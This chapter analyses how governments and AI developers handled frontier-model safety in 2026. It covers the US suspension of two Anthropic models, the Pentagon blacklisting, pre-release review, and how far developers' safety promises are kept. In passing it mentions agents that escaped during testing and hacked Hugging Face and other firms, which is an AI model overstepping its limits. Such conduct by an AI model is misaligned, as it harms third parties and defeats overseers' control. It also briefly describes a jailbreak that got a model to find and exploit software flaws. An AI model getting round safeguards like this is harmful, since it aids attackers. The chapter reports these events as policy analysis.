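Suppose a developer makes its filter against cyberattacks stricter. Officials in the same government disagree about the change. Those who promote exports worry that foreign buyers will switch to Chinese models. The military wants a version without the filter. The agency that protects hospitals and power grids from hackers wants the filter to be stricter still.

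The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 while its official policy was to get the world to use American AI. In March, the Pentagon blacklisted the company for keeping two restrictions on military use. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models because researchers had found a gap in the models' safeguards.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

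On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system in which the government tests models before their developers release them. The order ruled out any licence requirement. Ten days later, the government used export controls, a separate and much older power, to restrict two models that Anthropic had released on June 9.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

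The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which could produce the same demonstration.

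If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension removed very little danger, because a hacker could have used any of the other eight. A ban based on nationality also wouldn't stop American criminals. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government's directive to the company didn't include enough detail to allow a comparison. Officials may also have feared that one gap in the safeguards meant there were worse ones, and nobody could have ruled that out in an afternoon.

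The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Fable went back on sale worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside compute for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts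 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The government had therefore obtained a stricter safeguard than Anthropic had chosen. The new classifier probably added little protection, since it mostly blocked something that weaker models would still do. The promise of earlier testing may prove more valuable, because it applies to future models whose dangers nobody knows yet.

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the model to vetted partners first, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The request limited how much business OpenAI could take from Anthropic while Fable was off the market.

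### What investors and developers made of it

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected, favoring the government's role as a promoter of AI. He wrote that the president had said a year earlier that America would win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who said AI had progressed rapidly partly because developers were constantly trying to overtake one another.

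Investors worried about unpredictability. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the interventions "hugely bearish", meaning they would lower the value of AI companies. Mark Pincus, who has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, supported clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collected first-night reactions to the government's decision. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, couldn't tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic in particular or being extremely hawkish, but he called the decision "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release.

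There is little evidence that the suspension of Fable reduced Anthropic's revenue, which kept rising on an annualised basis between May and July. At the hypothetical loss of $88 million to $439 million per week worked out earlier, 18 days without Fable would have cost Anthropic roughly $230 million to $1.1 billion. The true figure was probably near the bottom of that range or below it. Those estimates are for a company without any of its recent models, but Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4.8, and few customers could have come to depend on a model that was three days old.

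Kedrosky's prediction also looks too gloomy so far, since Anthropic's share sale in November set a record. Investors might have paid even more without the risk of another suspension. Bove points out that the planned sale gave Anthropic a reason to make peace with the government, because few investors want to buy into a company whose products officials can suspend.

The restrictions also created costs for customers. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to a controlled model and determine which foreign employees could use those tools. If a company's software automatically switches to the newest Claude model, a Canadian engineer could cause a violation without knowing which model the software had used. These checks make any frontier model more expensive to adopt, even one the government never restricts.

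The suspension also gave those promoting AI in Europe a better argument for building competitors to American companies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own.

### How voluntary is pre-release review?

The executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies were to design the system within 60 days. It has four main parts:

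1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on meets that definition.
3. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. They work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

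The 30 days come before even a limited release, so the public may wait considerably longer.

The companies had a lot to gain from a short review. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At the middle estimate of $220 million per week of delay, a review that held up a release would cost a developer like Anthropic about $2.8 billion over 90 days, $940 million over 30 and $440 million over 14. The cost falls if the government tests the model while the developer is still testing it.

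Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The promoters seem to have prevailed, but the government was acting as a gatekeeper again within ten days of Trump signing the scaled-back order.

Lawyers doubted from the start that developers would feel free to refuse. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The suspension of Fable made that risk much easier to imagine. On June 24, while Fable was still off the market, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing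 Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

The White House said it had finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It makes sense to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published ones and attackers could learn from them. But the White House could safely disclose the procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can appeal.

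In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the White House accord. It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

Congress is considering three bills that would replace this arrangement with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

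- The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as release. It would also let the regulator limit how quickly capabilities grow.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check models.

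Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect make the administration's current approach official. If so, US developers already need the government's approval to release their best models, but they have no published rules for getting it. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal models, which the June controls affected only through the ban on foreign employees. But most of the act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. None of the bills has become law, and Trump has opposed federal legislation.

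### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government wanted fewer restrictions when it was the buyer. The US military began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the wording. It refused on February 26. This chronology comes from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

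The government did more than cancel its contract with Anthropic. It ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

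Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict:

- In California, a federal judge set aside one designation on August 27, writing that the government's record in support of it was "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
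- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018.

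The Pentagon has a serious case, because a commander can't rely on software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Elected governments are also arguably better placed than companies to decide which lawful weapons an army may use.

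But this argument only justifies buying from someone else. The Pentagon could do that easily. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that, within hours of the dispute, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Banning unrelated business between Anthropic and defence contractors made it more expensive to refuse the Pentagon's terms without making military software more reliable.

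Some of the judges' reasoning could also apply to any supplier. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model, including the OpenAI models the Pentagon bought instead, is unpredictable in this way.

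### What it costs to refuse the government

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue comes from businesses. A smaller supplier might not survive. For example, a hypothetical company earns $1 billion in profit a year, including $50 million from the military and $200 million from defence contractors. If it keeps a restriction and the military leaves, it loses 5% of its profit. If a blacklisting also drives away a quarter of the contractors, the total loss rises to 10%. A start-up that makes 90% of its profit from military software would lose nearly all of its profit in the same dispute, so it would probably accept whatever terms the military offers.

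Contractors may stop using Anthropic's products even where the law allows them. After the courts' first rulings in April, contractors could still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon, MeriTalk reported. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products completely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Keeping two sets of software and proving that they never mix may cost a contractor more than switching to another model.

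Refusing also benefited Anthropic in some ways. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute became public, and several trade associations supported the company in court. Its revenue kept growing fast. The publicity may well have made up for the harm to the company, although a second company that took the same stand would probably attract less attention.

Anthropic's restriction benefited outsiders less than its sacrifice might suggest. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics argued that its agreement with the Pentagon left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics are right, the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models for most of what Anthropic refused to allow.

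Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that turning the military away at the start is safer than selling to it with conditions. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic got into trouble after the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude. If cautious developers stay out of military work for this reason, the military will buy its AI from the developers with the fewest objections.

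### Promotion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 relied on deregulation and infrastructure investment to achieve what the president called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. The White House order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, signed that month, made it national policy to support the use of American AI around the world. Eleven months later, the administration barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models.

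Trump's statements in autumn 2026 were nearly as hard to reconcile. At the end of September he called the accord "morally binding" and praised developers' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

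These statements are compatible if Trump accepts restrictions that the White House can negotiate and drop, but not laws that would also bind the White House. That would suit a government that wants to remain a promoter, customer and gatekeeper of AI, but it doesn't help developers decide which safeguards they will need in two years.

China's government also promotes AI while planning to restrict it. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% uptake for AI devices and agents by 2027. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control. Because the planning agency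 is responsible for economic growth, it may write fairly mild safety rules. But the warning in Qiushi weakens the common argument in Washington that American restrictions are pointless because China will never accept any.

The European Union has the clearest legal powers of the three. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is now assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and could open formal investigations in December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

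A fine on that scale would be a weaker deterrent than it sounds. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its last quarter matches its third, the year's revenue will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. That is roughly what Anthropic would lose from a seven-week delay at the middle estimate. A developer that expected a one-in-four chance of being fined would accept a delay of no more than about two weeks to avoid it. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so the power to restrict sales is probably the stronger threat.

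The Commission may not be able to use these powers against the conduct that prompted its inquiries, because the agents escaped during testing and some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the lawyers are right, the EU can punish a developer for what a released model does but not for a similar accident in the laboratory, where the developer may use fewer safeguards.

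### Do governments correct commercial incentives?

The events of 2026 only partly support the hope, common among people who worry about the race between developers, that governments will make companies take into account the harm they do to others.

Governments have corrected commercial incentives when the harm was easy to picture and would have fallen on their own citizens or armed forces. Cyberattacks fit that description, and the US government delayed or suspended models from two competing developers within a few weeks. These actions came close to imposing a common rule on both companies, without the antitrust risk of an agreement between them.

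Governments strengthen commercial incentives when they want the product for themselves or see AI as a contest between nations. In the two-company game described earlier, each company rushes its release if an accident would cost it less than $5 billion. If a government adds a $2 billion contract to the $10 billion market, and the companies win or share it in the same way, that threshold rises to $6 billion. Companies facing a $5.5 billion accident cost would then rush instead of waiting, even if the government never asked them to hurry.

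The threat of government intervention gives developers a financial reason to adopt safeguards only if the safeguards make intervention less likely. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and a suspension would cost the developer $500 million. Under a published standard, the safeguard cuts the chance of a suspension from 40% to 10%. This saves the developer an expected $150 million, so the developer adopts it. But if officials suspend models for reasons nobody can foresee, and the chance is 25% with or without the safeguard, the safeguard saves nothing and a developer that cares only about profit won't pay for it.

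Fable's suspension looked much like the unpredictable case. Anthropic said it had given the model the strongest safeguards it had ever used, but the government suspended it while less protected models that could do the same task stayed on sale. Those models were less dangerous overall, so officials may have had good reason to treat Fable differently. The safeguards probably also helped Anthropic get the suspension lifted within three weeks. But other developers could easily conclude that they would gain more from good relations with the White House than from building another classifier.

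Unpredictable intervention can also discourage honesty. Anthropic said openly that Mythos was dangerous and that no safeguard was perfect, and its critics used those warnings to justify the controls. The next developer may therefore play down its model's dangers. A report by outside researchers led to the suspension, so developers have a new reason to discourage outside testing of their own models and to search their rivals' models for flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes with it, though there is no sign that Amazon's researchers wanted the model withdrawn.

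To address part of this problem, Anthropic has proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, since eight other models could do the same thing. If the government agreed to suspend models only for jailbreaks above a certain score, developers would know which safeguards were worth paying for.

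Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned Axios that developers might game any benchmark used to decide whether regulators intervene. They would also profit from a scale on which most jailbreaks count as minor, so the government would have to do at least some of the scoring itself.

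## Promises to hold back and what becomes of them

Developers of frontier models began promising to restrain themselves before governments showed much interest in the technology. They published policies on when they would stop developing or deploying a model, gave independent bodies a say over their boards, and pledged computing power to safety research. Many of these promises date from years when the companies earned little, so keeping them seemed unlikely to cost much revenue.

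A company faces what economists call a commitment problem when it gains by making a promise now but will later gain more by breaking it than by keeping it. Suppose a start-up that makes $20 million a year promises to stop selling its model for three months if the model fails a safety test. Keeping the promise would cost $5 million, and breaking it would cost perhaps $50 million in lost trust. A few years later the company makes $4 billion a year. The same pause would now cost $1 billion, while the cost of lost trust has risen to, say, $300 million. By then the company has hired the people the promise attracted. If it cares only about profit, it will break the promise or, more likely, rewrite it shortly before the test.

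With Anthropic's growth, a promise to stop selling for a month became about 14 times as expensive in the year to mid-2026.

Outsiders can rely on such a promise, even if they don't trust the people who made it, when four conditions hold:

- The trigger is clear. "We will stop if novices using the model complete this laboratory task" is clear, and "we will stop if the risk is unacceptable" is not.
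- Someone outside the company judges whether the trigger has been met.
- Breaking the promise costs more than keeping it.
- The company can't rewrite the promise alone.

A company may keep a promise that meets none of these conditions, because its leaders mean it. A promise that nobody can change may be a bad one, since tests of AI go out of date quickly. The fourth condition therefore requires only that somebody else agree to any change.

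### What safety frameworks have in common

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers require which safeguards before training or release. Twenty companies eventually agreed to publish one under commitments first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. In most of them, the developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and adds security and safeguards when a model comes close to having it.

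Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve explain how the company may update the framework, and so change any such conditions.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic would lose that much from about two hours of delay, at the lowest of the hypothetical estimates given earlier. The law makes it harder to ignore a framework quietly, but each developer writes its own and can lawfully replace a promise it finds too expensive, if it publishes the new version with a justification.

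### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2, the version in force in 2025, called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

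On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. The new version still says the company will delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios reported. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and outsiders can hardly check what it believes about its lead. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but people could reasonably disagree about whether that lead was significant.

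Version 3.0 also added requirements to publish safety roadmaps with detailed goals and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic says version 3.2 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The revised policy has a weaker trigger for pausing but provides for more outside review. Anthropic is more likely to keep the new promises because publishing a report costs far less than pausing, but a reviewer who finds a serious danger can only report it.

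Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Some revisions only clarified wording, and version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Others came at times that suited the company. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval to six months. The company explained that rushing makes the tests worse, which is plausible.

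A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the stricter of the company's security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps no company of its size could have stopped such a thief. But it dropped the requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the requirement would have applied.

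### What rivals' behaviour excuses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a clause about competitors before Anthropic's revision. Version 2, from April 2025, covers the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's announcement said that in this case "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

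Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and says the company's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, since a rival's release is public and OpenAI has to say when it uses the exception. But the clause could still allow much lower standards. If a rival blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 99% to 60% and still be more protective. The promise not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses that risk.

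The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". All three leading developers have thus made at least part of their restraint depend on what others do.

### Did Anthropic give in or grow up?

Critics think the companies are yielding to financial pressure. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, told Axios that the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. Tegmark also blames the companies for the race itself. He thinks they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into laws that would have bound their rivals too.

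Anthropic's answer, according to Williams and Freund, is that some of its old commitments only make sense if the rest of the industry adopts them too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who pushed for the change adds that the policy was never as strict as people thought, because it had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. The insider concedes that it was easy to believe the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

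Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed this history. One quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said a developer would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready, and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless others aren't delaying". I think most readers shared the commenter's understanding, but that the insider is right about what the policy allowed.

The argument that one company's restraint shifts customers to less careful companies depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful and a careless developer each serve half the market. The yearly chance of a disaster would be 1% if the careful one served everybody and 3% if the careless one did, and with the market split it is 2%. If the careful company withdraws and all its customers move to the other, the chance rises to 3%. But if the careless developer was taking risks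 only to keep up, and halves its 3% once it has no close rival, the chance falls to 1.5%. Gan's race model is closer to the second case, because one developer's restraint helps, though much less than a common rule would.

The wording of Anthropic's clause can't show which reading is right, because it would be the same under either. A delay costs a company most when rivals are close behind, which is also when it benefits the public least, since a rival will soon release something similar. At that point, a company protecting its revenue and a company thinking only of safety could both choose to stop delaying.

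The company's other decisions that week don't settle whether its motives were commercial either. On the day version 3.0 took effect, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use, which the company refused. A company concerned only with revenue would probably have agreed. But the military limits Anthropic kept put a modest share of its revenue at risk, while the unconditional promise to pause, which it gave up, could have made it lose its place at the frontier.

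### Who could order a costly delay?

A promise is also more believable if the people who would enforce it don't lose money by doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual corporate structures meant to achieve this.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, so the people a reckless release would endanger have no right to enforce that duty.

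The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company's prospectus gives them a special share that lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. The trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

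| Who | Can they order a delay? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's executives | Yes | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, through its control of the executives | The trust for four directors, the founders for three |
| Anthropic's trustees | No, they can only change directors and give advice | Unclear, because the trust agreement was unpublished as of early October |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | No | Not applicable |
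| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | The company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, it can halt a release | The non-profit foundation it belongs to |

The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but its majority is not secure. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out in October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and under the rules then in force the chief executive broke ties. Even with all the seats filled, the trust can count on only three. According to ifeng's account of a TechCrunch report, a board committee can refuse to approve the appointment of one of the trust's four directors, or that director's removal without cause, and let employees vote on it. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust,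 and that it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The trust's four members in October were a global health expert, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

Many employees own shares, so they are not neutral judges of a costly delay. They may also care more about safety than the average investor, and some joined Anthropic for that reason.

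The founders' share protects them from investors' objections equally well whether they delay a release or decide against a delay. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and one who does so keeps only a fifth of what a rushed release might add to it. That weakens the financial temptation to rush, though founders may want to win the race for other reasons. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

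OpenAI's rules are more explicit. Its chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI set this out in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025, so it can't easily withdraw the committee's power on its own. At least on paper, the committee comes closer to meeting the second and fourth conditions than anything in Anthropic's structure.

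Nothing obliges the committee to act, however, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, which should help him stay independent.

OpenAI's history shows how a board's legal power can fail when the board uses it. In November 2023 the company's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could delay a model for safety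 reasons. But a board that halted a profitable model would face the same employees and investors, with far more money at stake.

### The profit cap and the 20% pledge

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it needed outside money in 2019, it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's cap on investors' profits cost them nothing unless the company became one of the most valuable in history. Once that seemed possible, new investors wanted the cap removed. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company and kept the right to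 appoint and remove all its directors.

The non-profit's control survived better than the cap. Aprill considers the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. OpenAI couldn't rewrite this promise alone, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the change. Their involvement probably explains much of the difference.

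Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable power over its best-known pledge of resources. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. It formed a "superalignment" team for the work.

In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

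The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it didn't grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute then, the pledge came to 20 units over four years, or five a year. If its supply had grown to 1,000 units by the third year, keeping the promise would have taken 0.5% of that year's compute.

OpenAI never said how much the team should get in any given year, so it could put off most of the work without clearly breaking its promise. No auditor measured the compute, and the company faced no fine. The main penalty was the loss of researchers like Leike, who joined Anthropic. A better pledge would set a yearly share of current compute and let an outsider check it, though Anthropic's rough estimate of its own safety share suggests the accounting would be difficult.

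### Restraint that cost something

Developers have sometimes held back even when it hurt their business. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic finished a powerful chatbot in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI then got the public's attention and a long lead in consumer sales. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and it lost government business over its limits on military use. Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, without giving an amount.

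The clearest recent case came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was putting off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days earlier, and Axios had reported Anthropic staff's doubts about unreleased models six days earlier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and wasn't responding to a particular incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

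Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead writes that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Rojas reports that the models already on sale are unaffected.

If the next model reaches customers six weeks late as a result, the loss would be about $530 million to $2.6 billion, based on the earlier hypothetical figures of $88 million to $439 million a week. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can use the waiting chips for other work and may make up some of the lost time later.

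Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or make another government suspension less likely, though shares also move for unrelated reasons. But *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that some start-ups that depend on the two companies' models were worried after both pledged in September to slow the pace of development.

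The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, particularly since Mowshowitz had interpreted its prospectus a month earlier to mean that it wouldn't slow down on its own. But the delay was voluntary, and the company chose the reason, length and end date, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep a promise that forced it to stop at a bad moment. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and his largest promise is that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the same weakness, because only Anthropic can tell when that condition is met, and by then it would have more to lose by stopping than ever before.

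Anthropic also made a smaller promise at the same time that is easier to check. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The rule has a clear trigger and a fixed length, and the outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company could see whether staff follow it. The delay is also much shorter than the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested, so it holds the company back less.

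## Which restrictions last once a system is in use

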